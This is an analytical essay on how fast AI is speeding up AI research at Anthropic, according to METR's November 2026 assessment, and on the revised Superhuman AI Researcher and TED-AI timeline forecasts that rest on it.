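Both models need an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. In August 2026, estimates of coding uplift still varied widely. Anthropic then invited METR to study the question from inside the company, and METR published its assessment on November 5, 2026.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and did the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR is funded by donations, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,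 2026).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said this evidence could help other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose the fact that there were redactions.

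The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 |
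| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence about research taste.

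A one-time jump can look like a faster pace. If an index normally rises 10 points a year, a one-time jump of 10 points and a doubling of the pace both produce a 20-point year. The next year, the index rises 10 points if there was only a jump and 20 if the pace doubled. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that the release of Anthropic's Mythos model was a jump and that the pace is otherwise unchanged. The scores of internal models fit that explanation much less well, which makes it more plausible to extrapolate from the doubled pace.

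METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the reasons for the 80% figure, so outsiders can't examine them, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

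The date of a milestone can be disputed even when the milestone is defined by a continuous measurement. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches one such milestone when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that it already had. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

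### The November 2026 revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They translated METR's figures into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. One way to get this number is to attribute 80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, to AI, since $2^{0.8}\approx1.74$. An acceleration of this size would put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

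Their August forecasts put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%, even on Kokotajlo's settings. Kwa's equations would have done no better. They imply that AI was making overall progress about 1.1 times as fast by November 2026 with every input at the middle of its range, and only about 1.5 times as fast with every relevant input at its most favorable end. If METR is right, both the detailed model and the simple one underestimated the speed-up, so the error can't lie only in the AIFM's treatment of coding and taste as separate stages.

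Lifland and colleagues responded by forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) directly, mostly without dating the Automated Coder (AC) first.

| Method | Input | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
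| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how many research tasks have reached each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | How much more each point of the capability index adds to uplift than it used to | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in which better AI does more research | During 2027 |
| Filtered AIFM | Old simulations that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

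The research taste forecast uses a simplified version of the AIFM. It takes an estimate of AI's current taste and extends it at the recent rate of improvement until it reaches the SAR level. The two dates differ in whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the inputs.

A rough calculation shows how the method works. In the AIFM, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the research taste of a median one. With the model's December 2025 median estimate of how taste grows, AI needs about 195 times the effective compute to go from the median to that level. Kwa's rate of 13-fold per year, doubled on a log scale to match METR's finding, becomes 169-fold per year. An AI with median taste in September 2026 would then match the top researcher about a year later. If it started with half the median taste, it would take over six months longer. The forecast therefore depends heavily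 on the AI's starting level of taste, which nobody has a good way to measure.

**Labor uplift** gives the latest date in the table. Lifland and colleagues thought an exponential might be too slow, especially since the method ignores the speedup from automation. But they also thought staff might be exaggerating how much AI helped them.

Extrapolating automation levels uses a quantity much like Kwa's $f$ but gives a date about five years earlier. The faster pace explains much of the difference. Getting from 37.5% to 99% in the two years to the end of 2027 would require a $1/v$ of about 1 in Kwa's equations at the old pace, which is below the whole range, but about 2 at twice that pace, which is well inside it. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended the same Anthropic data and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of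 that year.

Lifland and colleagues reasoned that each additional point on the capability index must recently have been multiplying uplift by a larger factor than before, and they assumed that this factor would keep growing at a steady rate. The forecast is December 2027 if the staff's reports of uplift are taken at face value. It moves earlier, to July, if AI is assumed to have done almost nothing for research a year ago, because all of the speed-up would then have happened within twelve months, making the trend steeper.

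Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating. Lifland and colleagues inferred that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would have to come during 2027. That date depends on software improvements being able to sustain the acceleration, which is one of the main points in dispute.

**Filtered AIFM.** The old model gives the earliest date because, in most of the simulations that survive the filter, AI already has good research taste. In the median one, AI's taste matched the median researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations its AI designed were useful, or with OpenAI's data showing little use of AI for high-level planning. The filter uses the speed of progress as evidence of good taste, and that inference fails if something else caused the speed.

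Overall, the group forecast that SAR would probably arrive during 2027 and gave top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues also looked for reasons the AIFM had been wrong, including its settings and structure, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no firm conclusion.

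The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them rely on evidence from one company. Two use Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI helps them, and most of the others use METR's estimate of the pace or Anthropic's own records. If the staff overestimated AI's help, or if Anthropic's benchmark scores rose for reasons that won't last, several of the forecast dates would move later together.

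### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Cotra reasoned that if AI made Anthropic's overall progress twice as fast, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes from more training computation and better algorithms. If each supplies half of the progress and computation stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.

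Algorithmic progress comes from researchers' labor and from computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up 4 to 9 times to make algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times faster. Sustaining that pace takes an even larger speedup, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra very tentatively settled on a labor speedup of about 10 times and noted that it was close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported.

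Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt this chain. METR had ruled out training computation as the main cause, but not computation for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, since they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli calculated that twice the usual amount of experimental computation would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even without help from AI.

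This changes Cotra's result considerably. When labor and experimental computation matter equally, doubling the computation halves the uplift that researchers need, so 4 to 9 becomes 2 to 4.5. Tadepalli's follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), estimates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once the extra computation counts separately. It uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research in which

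$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labor}^{0.55} \times \text{experimental computation}^{0.45}$$

If the company increases computation in proportion to AI uplift, labor accounts for 55% of the combined effect of labor and computation. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%.

The extra computation may not diminish AI's contribution, since on Tadepalli's account Anthropic would have bought or reassigned the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive. For a forecast, it matters more whether the increase can continue. A company that doubles the share of its chips devoted to experiments from 30% to 60% can't double it again. If much of the acceleration came from such a shift, extending the past year's trend through 2027 gives too early a date, even if AI caused the shift.

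It is also unclear whether the staff's reports are believable. The 12-fold figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff chose an emoji to report their speed-up, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had used a more cautious sevenfold uplift, which would have been enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. But if AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computation for experiments, to losing its best AI.

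The 98% figure follows if speed grows only with the square root of staff size, roughly as in the AIFM. Matching a sevenfold speed-up would then take 49 times the staff. Tadepalli doubted that Anthropic's researchers would accept such a trade.

OpenAI had put a similar question to its own researchers, in a survey included in its November report. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its computation to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older model. The same two formulas give

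$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{0.6}} \approx 1.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{0.45/0.55} \approx 1.34$$

so both answers imply that the newer AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast. The two answers agree surprisingly well, considering that the respondents had no reason to calculate them from one model. An uplift of that size would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, which is close to the middle of Kwa's inputs.

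The survey uses a different baseline, though, and measures only the gain since GPT-5.2. If GPT-5.2 had made researchers twice as fast as they would be with no AI, the total uplift would be 2.6. The baseline matters less for explaining an acceleration that began in late 2025, since most of AI's earlier help was already part of the old pace. But OpenAI's researchers may gain less from AI than Anthropic's do, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade colleagues for software. Tadepalli expected the true uplift to be above 1.3 but far below 7.

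Tadepalli also cites competition between companies as evidence. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, the companies with the best internal models should have widened their lead. But Google DeepMind, which had seemed to be falling behind, returned to the front with its new Gemini models, and its research automation results looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. This evidence is weaker than the survey because, as Tadepalli concedes, public models can be equally capable while a gap remains between the internal ones, and a company can also catch up by spending more or copying what works.

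These objections concern what caused the doubling that METR estimated, and don't show that the estimate itself is wrong. The cause matters greatly to the filtered AIFM, which kept only simulations in which AI itself supplied a 1.7-fold acceleration. If AI supplied 44% of the doubling, again on a logarithmic scale, its contribution would be about 1.36-fold. The filter would then remove far fewer simulations, and February 2027 would no longer be a reasonable reading of the evidence.

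### Where the order went

The direct methods let a forecaster estimate when SAR will arrive without deciding when AC will arrive or how much it will speed up research. This removes one source of error, because a change in the AC date no longer automatically shifts every date after it.

But SAR still includes coding by definition. The research-taste method dates only one of SAR's two components, and SAR requires both. A forecast of July 2027 therefore assumes that AI will be able to take over all coding by then. To accept that date, even Kokotajlo would have to move his August median date for AC four months earlier, and Lifland would have to move his two and a half years earlier. METR's report may justify those changes, but the research-taste method does not.

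The order matters most in the step from SAR to TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 75% chance of arriving before 2028. If they give TED-AI a 35% chance of arriving before 2028, then TED-AI also arrives by that date in 47% of the futures where SAR does. If they give it a 65% chance, the share is 87%. Since most of the methods put SAR in the second half of 2027, the 65% forecast allows only a few months for AI to go from mastering AI research to mastering nearly all other intellectual work.

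*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that we should expect TED-AI soon after SAR because an SAR can do the research needed to build its successor. Tadepalli objects that METR's report covers only AI research and so contains no evidence about the step from SAR to TED-AI. A lack of data from other fields could delay that step, as could work whose success is hard to judge. Tadepalli finds the second obstacle plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter.

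The disagreement is about what fraction of the step from an SAR to TED-AI is research that AI can speed up. Suppose the step would take people ten years without AI, and an SAR makes research 25 times as fast. If all of the work is research, the step takes about five months. If one of the ten years is spent waiting for data from hospitals, courts and factories, it takes about 16 months. An SAR in August 2027 would lead to TED-AI around the start of 2028 in the first case and at the end of 2028 in the second. A forecaster who gave TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and then decides there is a 40% chance of such an obstacle, should lower the 65% to 39%.

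Mowshowitz is between the two camps. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. METR's findings changed his view only a little because he already expected rapid acceleration, based on the companies' statements. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. People who accept the same report can therefore revise their dates by very different amounts, depending on what they already believed.

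Mowshowitz and Lifland and colleagues both treat TED-AI as something that follows SAR. Yet companies don't have to wait for an SAR before they collect data from other fields. Writing $G$ for the research that remains after SAR and $T_{\text{data}}$ for the date when the data are ready, the endpoint arrives at

$$T_{\text{TED-AI}} = \max(T_{\text{SAR}} + G,\ T_{\text{data}})$$

If the data won't be ready until 2030, for example, moving SAR from 2029 to 2027 changes nothing. METR's assessment helps estimate $T_{\text{SAR}}$, but estimating $T_{\text{data}}$ would require evidence from the other fields, such as how quickly AI is learning work whose results take months to judge.
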